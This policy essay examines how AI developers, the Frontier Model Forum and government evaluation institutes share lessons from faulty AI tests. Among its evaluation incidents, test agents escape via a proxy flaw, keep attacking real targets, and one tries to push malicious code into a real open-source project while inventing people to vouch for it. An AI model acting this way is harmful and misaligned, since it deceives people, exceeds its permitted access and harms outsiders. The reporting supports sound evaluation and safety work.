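Keeping a document internal gives a company limited protection, because US plaintiffs can usually demand relevant internal records once a lawsuit begins. Fear of liability can therefore affect what employees write down. If they describe the cause of a problem vaguely to protect the company, their colleagues may learn nothing from it.

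### Legal privilege

Attorney–client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. A related rule gives some protection to material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. This gives companies a reason to put lawyers in charge of an investigation. Neither protection covers the underlying facts, so a plaintiff can still ask what the model did and obtain the transcripts.

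Legal privilege discourages sharing, because a company that shows a privileged document to an outsider usually loses the protection. If the lawyers' report contains the only clear explanation of a failure, the company has a strong reason not to share it with other evaluators.

A company can reduce this conflict by writing two documents. Engineers would record the conditions, events, cause and recommended check in one, and lawyers would use the other to analyse who might be liable. The engineers' record would not be privileged, but a plaintiff could probably obtain most of its facts anyway. The record also doesn't need to judge anyone's conduct. "The name check covered only well-known domains" would be more informative to other evaluators than "we were careless", and less damaging in court. The company would still be giving plaintiffs a clear summary of facts they might otherwise have to piece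 together from thousands of transcripts.

### The argument over safe harbour

A safe harbour would protect organisations that share in good faith from some of these consequences. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or giving competitors an advantage. In the two-company example, removing the legal risk would lower the cost from 6 back to 2, and the companies could sustain sharing again. Supporters can also argue that plaintiffs lose little, since without protection the company might never have written the report. The US aviation regulator waives some penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations, and GovAI, a think tank, has suggested piloting a safe harbour for AI.

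The objection to a broad safe harbour is that it weakens accountability, because people harmed by a model may have no good source of evidence besides the company. Anthropic, for example, held the transcripts of intrusions that the affected organisations had missed. Under a broad safe harbour, a company could make a reckless decision, report it and then stop the victims from using the report against it. The company would also have less reason to avoid reckless decisions.

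Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs and regulators from using the shared report as evidence but let them prove the same facts from transcripts and logs. They could exclude deliberate or reckless conduct from this protection, and require the company to notify affected third parties first. This seems better than immunity for the failure itself because victims would keep their claim, although they would have to do more work to prove it.

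A narrow rule of this kind would not remove all the risk for companies, because a plaintiff's lawyer could learn from a report which transcripts to demand, even if nobody could use the report itself in court. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by also keeping the reports confidential, but outsiders would then find it harder to check whether companies were abusing the protection.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

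The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act already gives companies a safe harbour for sharing cyber threat indicators (information that helps others recognise an attack or a weakness) and defensive measures with each other or with the government. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists an antitrust exemption, protection of attorney–client privilege and confidential treatment of business information given to the government. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* adds limits on how regulators may use what companies share. These protections apply to sharing and do not excuse a company for causing a breach.

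As of November 23, 2026, the Act was in force but due to expire on December 11, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). It first expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it, let it lapse again early in 2026, renewed it in February and extended it in September, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The February renewal applied retroactively, but a company deciding whether to share something during a lapse cannot count on Congress to do that again.

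The Act would cover only some lessons from AI assessments. It would probably cover the flaw in OpenAI's proxy, because an attacker could use it to break into a computer system. The open connection in Irregular's tests is less certain. A warning about it could have helped protect the real companies that the models attacked, which sounds like preventing a cybersecurity threat, but a court might see it as advice about running tests. The Act almost certainly doesn't cover the faulty CVE-Bench grader or the easy format of the virology test, because neither threatened a computer system. But lessons like these also carry the least legal risk, since the mistakes harmed nobody and reveal little about a company's commercial plans.

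The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the bill would also add a definition of AI and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Even if the House text becomes law, the Act would probably not cover faulty graders or weak elicitation, because it would still be about threats to computer systems.

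## Sharing between companies

The six competing developers in the Frontier Model Forum have had a private channel for safety information since March 2025, when they all signed an agreement to share certain findings with each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The same six were members in May 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions that, before the agreement, Anthropic had published several ways to jailbreak models (get past their safeguards with specially written prompts) and OpenAI had published reports on threats. The Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies about this work. Since both companies published the material anyway, they lost little by sharing it. The agreement also covers findings that a company would rather keep from the public.

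### From a finding to a permitted use

A Frontier Model Forum member that wants to share a finding has to relate it to one of three categories. The definitions in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* have hardly changed since 2025.

| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Flaws that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functioning | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning (planting harmful material in training data) |
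| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it | Possible attackers, their methods, signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, model autonomy |

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed nine purposes for which companies may use a finding shared with them: detecting threats, developing models more safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety guidance, monitoring for misuse and looking for weaknesses in their own systems. Most of these purposes have a further limit. For example, a company that receives a collection of jailbreaks may use it to generate training data that closes a known safety gap, but not to improve the model in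 unrelated ways.

Much less is public about what happens between sending a finding and using it. The Forum spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers defining the scope and the legal protections. It then built what it calls a legal and technical architecture, which is supposed to keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee that this was a voluntary "side agreement" and that every member was party to it (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Felstead complained in 2025 that very few details about the mechanism were public. The Forum has since added the list of uses, but not much about the mechanism itself.

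It is unclear whether a sender can choose which members receive a finding, whether the Forum's staff read it, and what happens to a company that misuses it. The word "voluntary" suggests that no member has to share anything. The Forum's staff could make withholding easier to spot by tracking who contributes, but outsiders don't know whether they do.

### Whether a faulty test fits a category

The published categories cover problems with models and dangers from models. None of the Forum's examples mentions a failure of method, which is a problem with a test. The table below applies the categories to some of the lessons from earlier sections.

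| Lesson | Closest category | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Agents found an unknown flaw in OpenAI's proxy and escaped | Capabilities of concern | Well for what the agents could do, less well for the flaw, which was in ordinary software |
| Irregular's test machines could reach the internet | Vulnerabilities | Poorly, since the fault was in a supplier's set-up and the models worked normally |
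| The CVE-Bench grader passed models that had only overloaded the server | Capabilities of concern | Poorly, since the fault affected the measurement of an ability and not the ability itself |
| Models kept attacking when the signs pointed to a real target | Capabilities of concern | Fairly well, as a case of model autonomy |

So a member could probably have told the others how its model behaved in Irregular's tests. It is less clear whether the member could have given them the more useful advice to check their network connections.

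The categories can arguably be read broadly. The Forum requires only that information "relate to" one of them, and a broken grader in a hacking test does relate to hacking ability. Evaluating models is one of the nine permitted uses, and the Forum thinks that voluntary channels are the best place for near misses. However, it describes the agreement as covering matters "unique to frontier AI", and unintended internet connections are a much older problem. An engineer would probably share the lesson anyway, but a lawyer might not approve the message, because the antitrust protection presumably depends on staying within the agreed scope. The Forum could settle the question by adding "faults in evaluations and test environments" to its examples.

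Even with that change, the lesson might not reach the people who need it, because the Forum restricts sharing to its members and Irregular is a supplier. If Anthropic had found the open connection in January and shared it only through the Forum, the other developers would have learned about it, but Irregular, which could close it, would not have. It is unclear from the public documents whether members may pass findings on to their suppliers. Anthropic was free to tell Irregular directly, as it did in July, but there is a risk that staff will assume telling the Forum is enough.

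### What the members exchanged in the first year

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to work on "dual-use" prompts, questions that someone could ask for a harmless or a harmful reason. This work produced datasets for testing models and guidance on how they should respond. In May, the Forum said that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

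This is plausible, since the companies face many of the same jailbreaks and a ready-made collection saves each of them some work. But outsiders can't check it, because the Forum has not described any of the improvements or said how many findings there were, how many companies contributed, or how long a finding took to reach the others. There is also no sign that an independent reviewer has looked at the exchange.

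The Forum could publish some of this without exposing a jailbreak. The most useful figure would be the proportion of findings that led at least one recipient to change something, because companies may send each other a lot of material they don't need. With six members, a breakdown by category might reveal which company sent what, so the Forum might have to publish a yearly total instead.

The Forum promised in February to share more about the dual-use resources later in the year, and in May it promised lessons from the sharing itself "over the coming months". On September 10, its list of Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* contained no further update on information sharing and no title that obviously matched the dual-use resources. (Some of them may be too sensitive to publish, as the Forum had warned.)

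The list also had no title about the breaches in Irregular's tests, although all four affected developers were members of the Forum. As far as is known, the warnings to OpenAI, Meta and Google came from Irregular. Members may have shared more through the Forum in private. That would be the best evidence so far that the channel works for sharing failures of method, so the Forum would have good reason to mention it.

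### Stopping rivals from copying models

The best-documented use of the channel concerns a commercial threat, adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. It has many legitimate uses, and developers often distil their own models into smaller ones. It becomes "adversarial" when an outsider does it on a large scale in breach of the developer's terms of service. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

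There is a real safety argument for this. Meserole points out that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if its maker releases it openly. American developers also have a clear commercial interest. According to an unnamed source in the Hindustan Times report, US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs them billions of dollars in profit each year.

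The two-company example from the previous section helps explain why rivals would cooperate so readily against copiers. In that example, sharing a lesson lowered the sharer's payoff by 2 and brought it nothing in that round, so each company did better by withholding. But if A tells B how to recognise a copier, A gains when B blocks it, because a cheap imitation of B's model would compete with A's products too. If that gain is worth 3, sharing leaves A better off by 1 whether or not B shares anything in return, so the companies don't need trust or repeated exchange.

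A company usually gains less from sharing a lesson about a faulty test. Company A benefits a little if Company B avoids an embarrassing breach, since the public and lawmakers may blame the whole industry, but A also has to admit its own mistake. The cooperation on distillation is good evidence that the channel exists and that three rivals are willing to use it, but it may not mean that they will share their failures.

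It also suggests that members can read the categories broadly when they want to. The closest category to distillation is threats, which covers unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it. Someone copying a model this way may need only ordinary access, used in a way the developer forbids. Calling this a threat takes some interpretation, and calling an open test environment a vulnerability would not take much more. However, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on distillation under antitrust and export-control law, so the companies' lawyers may not be entirely comfortable with this interpretation.

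### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Two developers can also cooperate directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results that August. Both companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Felstead cites the exercise as an example of "cross red teaming", which he expects to reveal a company's blind spots about its own models.

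OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 would put a developer's instructions above a user's conflicting ones, resist jailbreaks, invent facts or scheme against their instructions. The Claude models handled conflicting instructions very well, slightly better than OpenAI's o3, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. They refused to answer up to 70% of the factual questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more false statements.

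Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. It found o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved as its own models overall, but it was concerned about how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with harmful requests. Every model except o3, including Anthropic's own, sometimes flattered users too much.

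The refusals show how another company's model can expose a weakness in a test. Take two imaginary models that each face 100 questions:

| | Refuses | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Bold model | 10 | 45 | 45 |

If two models are each right half the time when they answer, but the more cautious one answers a third as many questions, it will look three times better on a test that counts wrong answers and three times worse on one that counts right answers. A developer whose models all refuse at similar rates could use either score for years without noticing the difference, but would notice it as soon as it tested another company's model that had been trained to refuse at a different rate.

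OpenAI warned that an exact comparison between the companies' models would be hard to do fairly, because each company knew its own models much better. Scenarios that a company has refined on its own models may also seem artificial to another company's model. If that model behaves differently, the cause could be the model or the test, and the two companies would have to compare transcripts to find out which.

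Cross-testing of this kind would not have revealed the fault in Irregular's tests, because each company ran its own tests and had no reason to inspect the other's test machines. The companies could learn more about their methods by exchanging tests as well. If Anthropic had to install and run one of OpenAI's hacking exercises, its engineers would need to know what the machines could connect to, how the grader worked and what the prompt assumed. They would probably ask questions that OpenAI's staff had stopped asking. Exchanging tests would take more work and trust than testing a public model, and both companies would have to keep the exchanged test out of their training data.

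Felstead treats the disclosure of incidents and near misses between companies as a separate form of cooperation. He expects it to speed up learning and prevent repeated mistakes, but describes it only in general terms. The 2025 exercise doesn't test this expectation, because the companies exchanged findings about models that were already public, and neither had much to disclose about them.

### Independent scores

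The 2023 White House commitments included a promise to share safety information with other companies and governments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the 16 signatories were keeping their promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, four of which concern information sharing.

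| What the company had to show | Companies that did |
|---|---|
| It takes part in a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 (56.3%) |
| Its forum or mechanism shares information on risks | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |
| It shares non-public information with a government | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |

The perfect score in the first row is weak evidence of sharing. Every company got the point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether its members exchanged information about risks there. The third row is more relevant to sharing lessons. Most of the seven companies earned that point through the Frontier Model Forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on sharing with governments, because they had signed agreements that gave the US institute access to their models.

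Forum members averaged 74.4% across all 30 indicators, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. Membership itself earned some of those points, but not enough to explain the gap of almost 34 percentage points, because all four sharing indicators together are worth only 13.3. The companies that joined may already have been the ones that took the commitments most seriously, so the gap doesn't show that the Forum improved its members' behaviour.

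These scores measure what companies publish about sharing, so a company that quietly warned a competitor about a bad test would get no credit for it. The commitments were also so vague that the two people who scored each company initially agreed on only about three-quarters of all the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The evidence ends on December 31, 2024, three months before the Forum's members signed their agreement. If someone repeated the study today, all six members could presumably point to the agreement, but that wouldn't show whether they had shared anything.

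A second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They cover risk management as a whole, so they don't measure how well companies share with each other. But the study also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best existing practice among the 12 on each criterion.

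All of these policies are public, so any company could have copied the better parts of its competitors' policies without an agreement or a confidential channel. The gap was largest for governance, where a company that adopted the best existing practices would score 75%, while the median score was 20%. Some companies may have had good reasons not to copy, and the study scored written commitments, which may differ from practice. Even so, companies evidently don't adopt a competitor's better practice just because they can read about it, and a private channel might have the same problem.

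### A private agreement among six companies

The Frontier Model Forum has not published the agreement, and several developers are outside it, including SpaceXAI, Mistral, Cohere and all the Chinese companies. The Forum argues that limiting the agreement to a short list of serious risks brings together the teams working on those risks and gives them information they can use. If members shared everything, it says, the important warnings would get lost and busy people would stop taking part. The Forum calls the six companies a first step. Meserole adds that building on trusted relationships is faster than starting new institutions.

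This is a good argument for a narrow range of subjects. It is also a fair argument for starting with a few companies, because every additional recipient could leak a working jailbreak. It is a much weaker reason to leave out developers that run the same public benchmarks. A warning about a faulty grader is of little use to an attacker, so the Forum could send such warnings to a wider group than it trusts with jailbreaks.

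None of this explains why the text of the agreement is private. Rules for handling secrets can be public. FIRST, for example, publishes its Traffic Light Protocol. The Forum's lawyers may worry that plaintiffs would search a published agreement for signs of collusion, but publication would also let outsiders confirm that the agreement excludes prices and release dates, and it would settle whether a faulty test qualifies. The Forum could redact the parts that describe its security measures.

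The Forum said in February 2026 that it intended to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this and exploring how to share with governments. Its September publications list had no announcement of a new member, a pilot with outsiders or a wider scope.

OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with two other Forum members, Anthropic and Google, on a standards organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Under the reported plan, the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors,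 according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Common rules for reporting incidents could make the companies' accounts easier to compare. But the plan seems to be about standards rather than the exchange of lessons, and nobody has explained how the body would work alongside the Forum.

A wider group of ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, has signed the looser "Paris call for AI safety and security". It commits them to provide early warnings and allow some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Neither the Forum's agreement nor the Paris call covers both Mistral and Google, so if Mistral found a fault in a test that both companies use,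 it would have to contact Google informally or publish the warning.

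## Sharing between government institutes

Government institutes don't sell AI models, so they don't risk losing customers by admitting that a test was faulty. Several institutes can also run the same test on the same model and compare the results. Members of an international network have tried this three times since November 2024, and have published far more about what went wrong than the Frontier Model Forum has about its private exchange.

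### The network and its members

A group of governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to connect their AI safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described it at the time as a gathering of separate bodies, with no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions.

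In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety" and fits the members' joint work, which had mostly been comparing methods. The UK is the network's coordinator for 2026 and took on the job of turning shared lessons into more detailed guidance, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The network still had the same ten members in July 2026.

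The three joint exercises grew more ambitious each time:

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Models with code letters from A to F, some of them open |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Harmful requests, hacking | Fraud and data leaks by agents, hacking |
| Languages | 14, in one of the tests | 10 | 9, in the fraud and leak tests |
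| Who ran the tests | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with reruns by Australia and Japan; the UK for hacking | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; the UK, the EU and Australia for hacking |

The other members translated questions, checked grades or read transcripts. The US helped to analyse the hacking tests in February 2025 but is not listed as a participant for July.

### The same maths test at three institutes

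For the pilot, the institutes chose a model that anyone can download, so nobody needed special access. They knew two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy for the model, but they wanted to study the process of testing together.

One of the easy benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same examples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported scores of 89.9% for Singapore and 96.4% for the US. The teams then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and had set different limits on how much it could write. A limit that is too low cuts the model off before it states an answer, and extracting the wrong part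 of the text causes a correct solution to be marked wrong. After the fix, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

In other words, Singapore's first run counted 10.1% of the answers as wrong and the corrected run only 3.8%, so about 60% of the apparent errors came from the test. A score of 89.9% doesn't look suspicious by itself. Without two other scores to compare it with, Singapore would have had little reason to search for a fault. (The UK got 94.8%, perhaps because it used different worked examples.)

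The institutes chose different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test. Some of its questions have no answer in the text, which shows whether a model makes one up. The US spent extra time improving its instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the model scored 82.7. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's basic instructions and four examples, and 73.3 with the UK's basic instructions and no examples. None of these scores is a mistake, but a government that had decided to act on any score above 80 would have acted only on the US result.

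Only the US ran the multilingual test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The test may have overstated this gap, because all the worked examples were in English. The network concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

One lesson from the pilot is that institutes should agree on their methods before they start, possibly by registering the experiment in advance, and decide how to report negative results. They should also report the range of scores when they have good reasons to use different prompts.

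### Ten languages in February 2025

In the next exercise, which followed up on the point about native speakers, Singapore and Japan led tests of whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The full set had 699 prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Members translated them from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore ran the two models being tested in all ten languages, a third model graded the answers, and people in the participating countries checked the grades.

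Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, usually within 10–15%. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese, using slightly different software and machines to run the models. Most of the problems the exercise revealed were in the grading. The automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, but native speakers who checked them found errors, especially in Telugu and Farsi. In several languages, models sometimes gave a warning followed by some of the harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would be impolite. A grader that looks for an explicit "no" could easily misread both kinds of answer.

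Some human graders were also inconsistent, changing their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few people to cross-check the grades. The members introduced a "not applicable" category for answers that fitted neither grade. They concluded that graders need more detailed rules, that translators should adapt prompts to the local culture, and that evaluators should repeat their runs, since the main results came from a single run per language.

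In a separate part of the exercise, the UK tested Mistral Large on two sets of hacking tasks, one of them from France. Japan and South Korea translated the tasks so the members could see whether the prompt's language affected the model's hacking ability.

### Agents in July 2025

The July exercise moved from chat to agents. Singapore led the tests of fraud and data leaks, which used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the task was harmless, but the agent came across a malicious instruction in a file or had to notice by itself that a text it was about to post contained a password.

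The agents' tools only imitated real actions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that this made the test less realistic but avoided unexpected effects on the real world. The team wrote the tools by hand because a language model simulating a tool may reply differently each time, which would have made it harder to compare results across languages.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that even in English the agents behaved safely in only about 40% of cases. The two models used as graders disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. With errors that large, an evaluator relying on automatic grades could conclude little from a difference of a few points between two languages. The participants recommended grading an agent's steps and reasoning as well as the outcome,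 because an agent can plan something harmful and fail only through incompetence.

The UK led the hacking tests, in which two open models attempted tasks from two public benchmarks. The institutes varied the settings one after another to see which mattered. More randomness in the output made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. Doubling the limit on how much text the agents could produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), led to almost no extra successes. UK AISI cautions that this may not hold for more capable models, and it later found that higher limits do help stronger hacking agents. Other evaluators should therefore copy the method of checking how the success rate changes with the limit, but choose their own limit.

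Finally, the transcripts showed that the agents ran into faults in the test machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. These tasks could still be solved another way, but a weaker model might not find it. The participants advised evaluators to check that every task can be solved.

### Whether the next exercise applied the lesson

The pilot's main lesson was that institutes should agree on their settings before they start. Three months later, they agreed on all the prompts for the hacking tests at the start. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this sped up the review and saved time they might have spent reconciling results afterwards.

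The next exercise applied the lesson but was not much of a test of it, because the UK ran all the hacking tasks itself and there were no other institutes' scores to compare. The July exercise was a more demanding test. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia first ran both benchmarks with the same randomness setting, ten attempts per task and the same token limit. Each institute then changed something, so if a score moved, they had a good idea why. Close agreement between the three institutes' first scores would be the best evidence that the lesson worked, but UK AISI's summary does not give those scores.

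However, institutes that agree on every setting can miss a fault they all share. The institutes found Singapore's fault in 2024 because their code was different. If all three had used Singapore's settings, they would all have scored about 90% and missed the fault. A joint test should probably standardise the settings that affect the model and let at least one institute write its own grading code. The Australian and Japanese reruns in February 2025 introduced some variation, but only in the environment in which the model ran.

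Other lessons carried over from February to July. Seah and colleagues report that they used two models as graders, up from one in the previous exercise, and asked the human graders to record more than a pass or a fail. The two automatic graders often disagreed, so the participants at least knew not to rely on either.

### From joint tests to common guidance

In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, together with people from industry and technical organisations. The following February the network published eight areas of consensus. Evaluations should:

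- have a clear objective
- be transparent and repeatable
- match the model's settings to the purpose of the test
- include quality checks
- appear separately in reports
- have headline findings that non-specialists can understand
- give valid results, with their uncertainty
- take account of different languages and cultures

The points on this list are general, which probably made it easier for ten governments to agree on them. One begins, "Evaluations should be done for a reason." An evaluator with a faulty grader could agree with every point and still not know what to check. The open questions were more revealing. The members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability leads to harm, what to prioritise with limited resources, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test whole AI systems as opposed to models.

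By the time the members met again in Seoul in July 2026, three of them had each written about one open question, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France recommended starting from the decision that a test should inform. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Canada argued for being as open as possible about methods while withholding hazardous datasets and jailbreak details.

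The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, that month. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or another model grades the answers, and is mainly for third-party evaluators. It is much more specific than the consensus list, and at least five of its instructions could each prevent an identifiable mistake.

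| Instruction | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|
| Adjust prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another | An inflated score, because the evaluator fitted the prompts to the questions |
| Compare early results with published scores and investigate large differences | Testing a degraded copy of the model, or losing correct answers as Singapore did |
| Begin with small runs and check the logs | Finding a bug only after paying for the full test |
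| Record the model version, provider, code version and settings for each run | Being unable to tell which results a fault affected |
| Compare a sample of automatic grades with human ones | Relying on a grader that is too lenient |

For the separate sets of questions, the document even suggests sizes. An evaluator should explore with two to five questions, use 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keep 20–30% for the final score. (These are rules of thumb, and a very large benchmark doesn't need such a big share for adjustments.)

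Other passages are too vague to help. Evaluators can't tell from "sandboxing environments carefully" what they should check. The advice to switch off internet access "where not essential" is better, but its purpose is to stop models from looking up the answers. It also depends on the evaluator's judgement of what is essential, and UK AISI had considered internet access and decided that its hacking agents needed it.

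A larger limitation is that the document excludes tests of agents and the configuration of the environments they run in, and refers readers to other guidance for both. It was therefore not meant to prevent the breach at Hugging Face or UK AISI's own incident, which both happened in the month the network finished it. The members say they will cover agents next. They had held a joint exercise on testing agents a year earlier, long before agreeing on guidance for it.

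### What UK AISI has published about its own work

An institute can share lessons on its own, without first getting other institutes to agree. UK AISI's *Early lessons* (2024) describes how the institute prepared for tests that it might have only a few days to finish before a company released a model. Staff designed the experiments and drafted the report in advance, leaving gaps for the results, so that reviewers had time to find mistakes. They also kept the tasks used for improving prompts separate from those used for the final score.

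Both practices appear in the network's document two years later. The separation of tasks became the detailed instruction about sets of questions. The advance preparation appears only in the glossary, under "preregistration", where the network repeats the earlier description almost word for word and calls this preparation best practice. The main text contains no instruction for evaluators to do it.

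The security section of the 2024 post also shows that the institute's concern at the time was secrecy. Staff used code names for companies and for each test, and could see only the information they needed. The institute wanted companies to promise not to log its questions. The section does not cover the risk that an agent might harm outsiders during a test.

That happened in July 2026, in the 122 runs described earlier. UK AISI published its account in August, and it named the models. The runs involved seven models on two simulated networks, one of them new. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in one run. These figures allow a more useful calculation than the total of 10 runs in 122:

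| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 |

Another evaluator would need 13 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing such behaviour at the rate for Mythos 5, or about 35 at the overall rate. The absence of incidents in the other five models is only mildly reassuring, because models that misbehaved in 5% of runs would still have about a one in ten chance of completing 44 runs without an incident.

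In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it, but the project's maintainer refused the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) adds that the agent had mistaken two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because keywords and internet addresses happened to match. This resembles the matching name in Irregular's exercise. Restricting the agent's connections would have helped, but checking invented names in advance might not have, since the agent found the coincidences itself.

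UK AISI disclosed that it had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and that it had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The institute also disclosed that it already had fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the hacking tests. Its own guidelines recommended adapting the test environment to each evaluation.

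The misconfigured prompts are an even clearer case of a lesson that didn't carry over. In July 2025, UK AISI led the part of the joint exercise that advised evaluators to verify that every task is solvable. A year later, some of its agents wrongly believed that their task had no permitted solution. In the institute's defence, the earlier faults were in the test machines and this one was in the prompt, and the 2025 advice was about scores that come out too low and didn't suggest that an agent might attack someone. But checking whether the agent had what it needed would have guarded against both low scores and attacks, and UK AISI now plans to add such a check.

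The institute now also requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and is building monitoring that can block an action during a test. iTnews reports that the institute had scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. Other evaluators can act on most of this, because they know which models misbehaved and under which conditions, and can check whether their own prompts rule out contact with real people.

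### National security and access to unreleased models

The joint exercises concerned methods and, as far as the published accounts show, used only released models. Singapore has proposed a separate pilot for sharing incidents. The most valuable lessons are often harder to share. Adan and colleagues point out that governments may not want to tell all the other members how well a model can assist with cyberattacks. They suggest sharing the methods for testing this only among countries that already exchange intelligence. Four of the ten members, Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so they could easily form a smaller circle within the network.

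It would also be hard for outsiders to see. UK AISI and CAISI have worked together on tests and their guide to reading transcripts without involving the other eight. This is probably faster than asking ten governments, but Kenya or South Korea can learn from a fault only if the two institutes decide to publish it.

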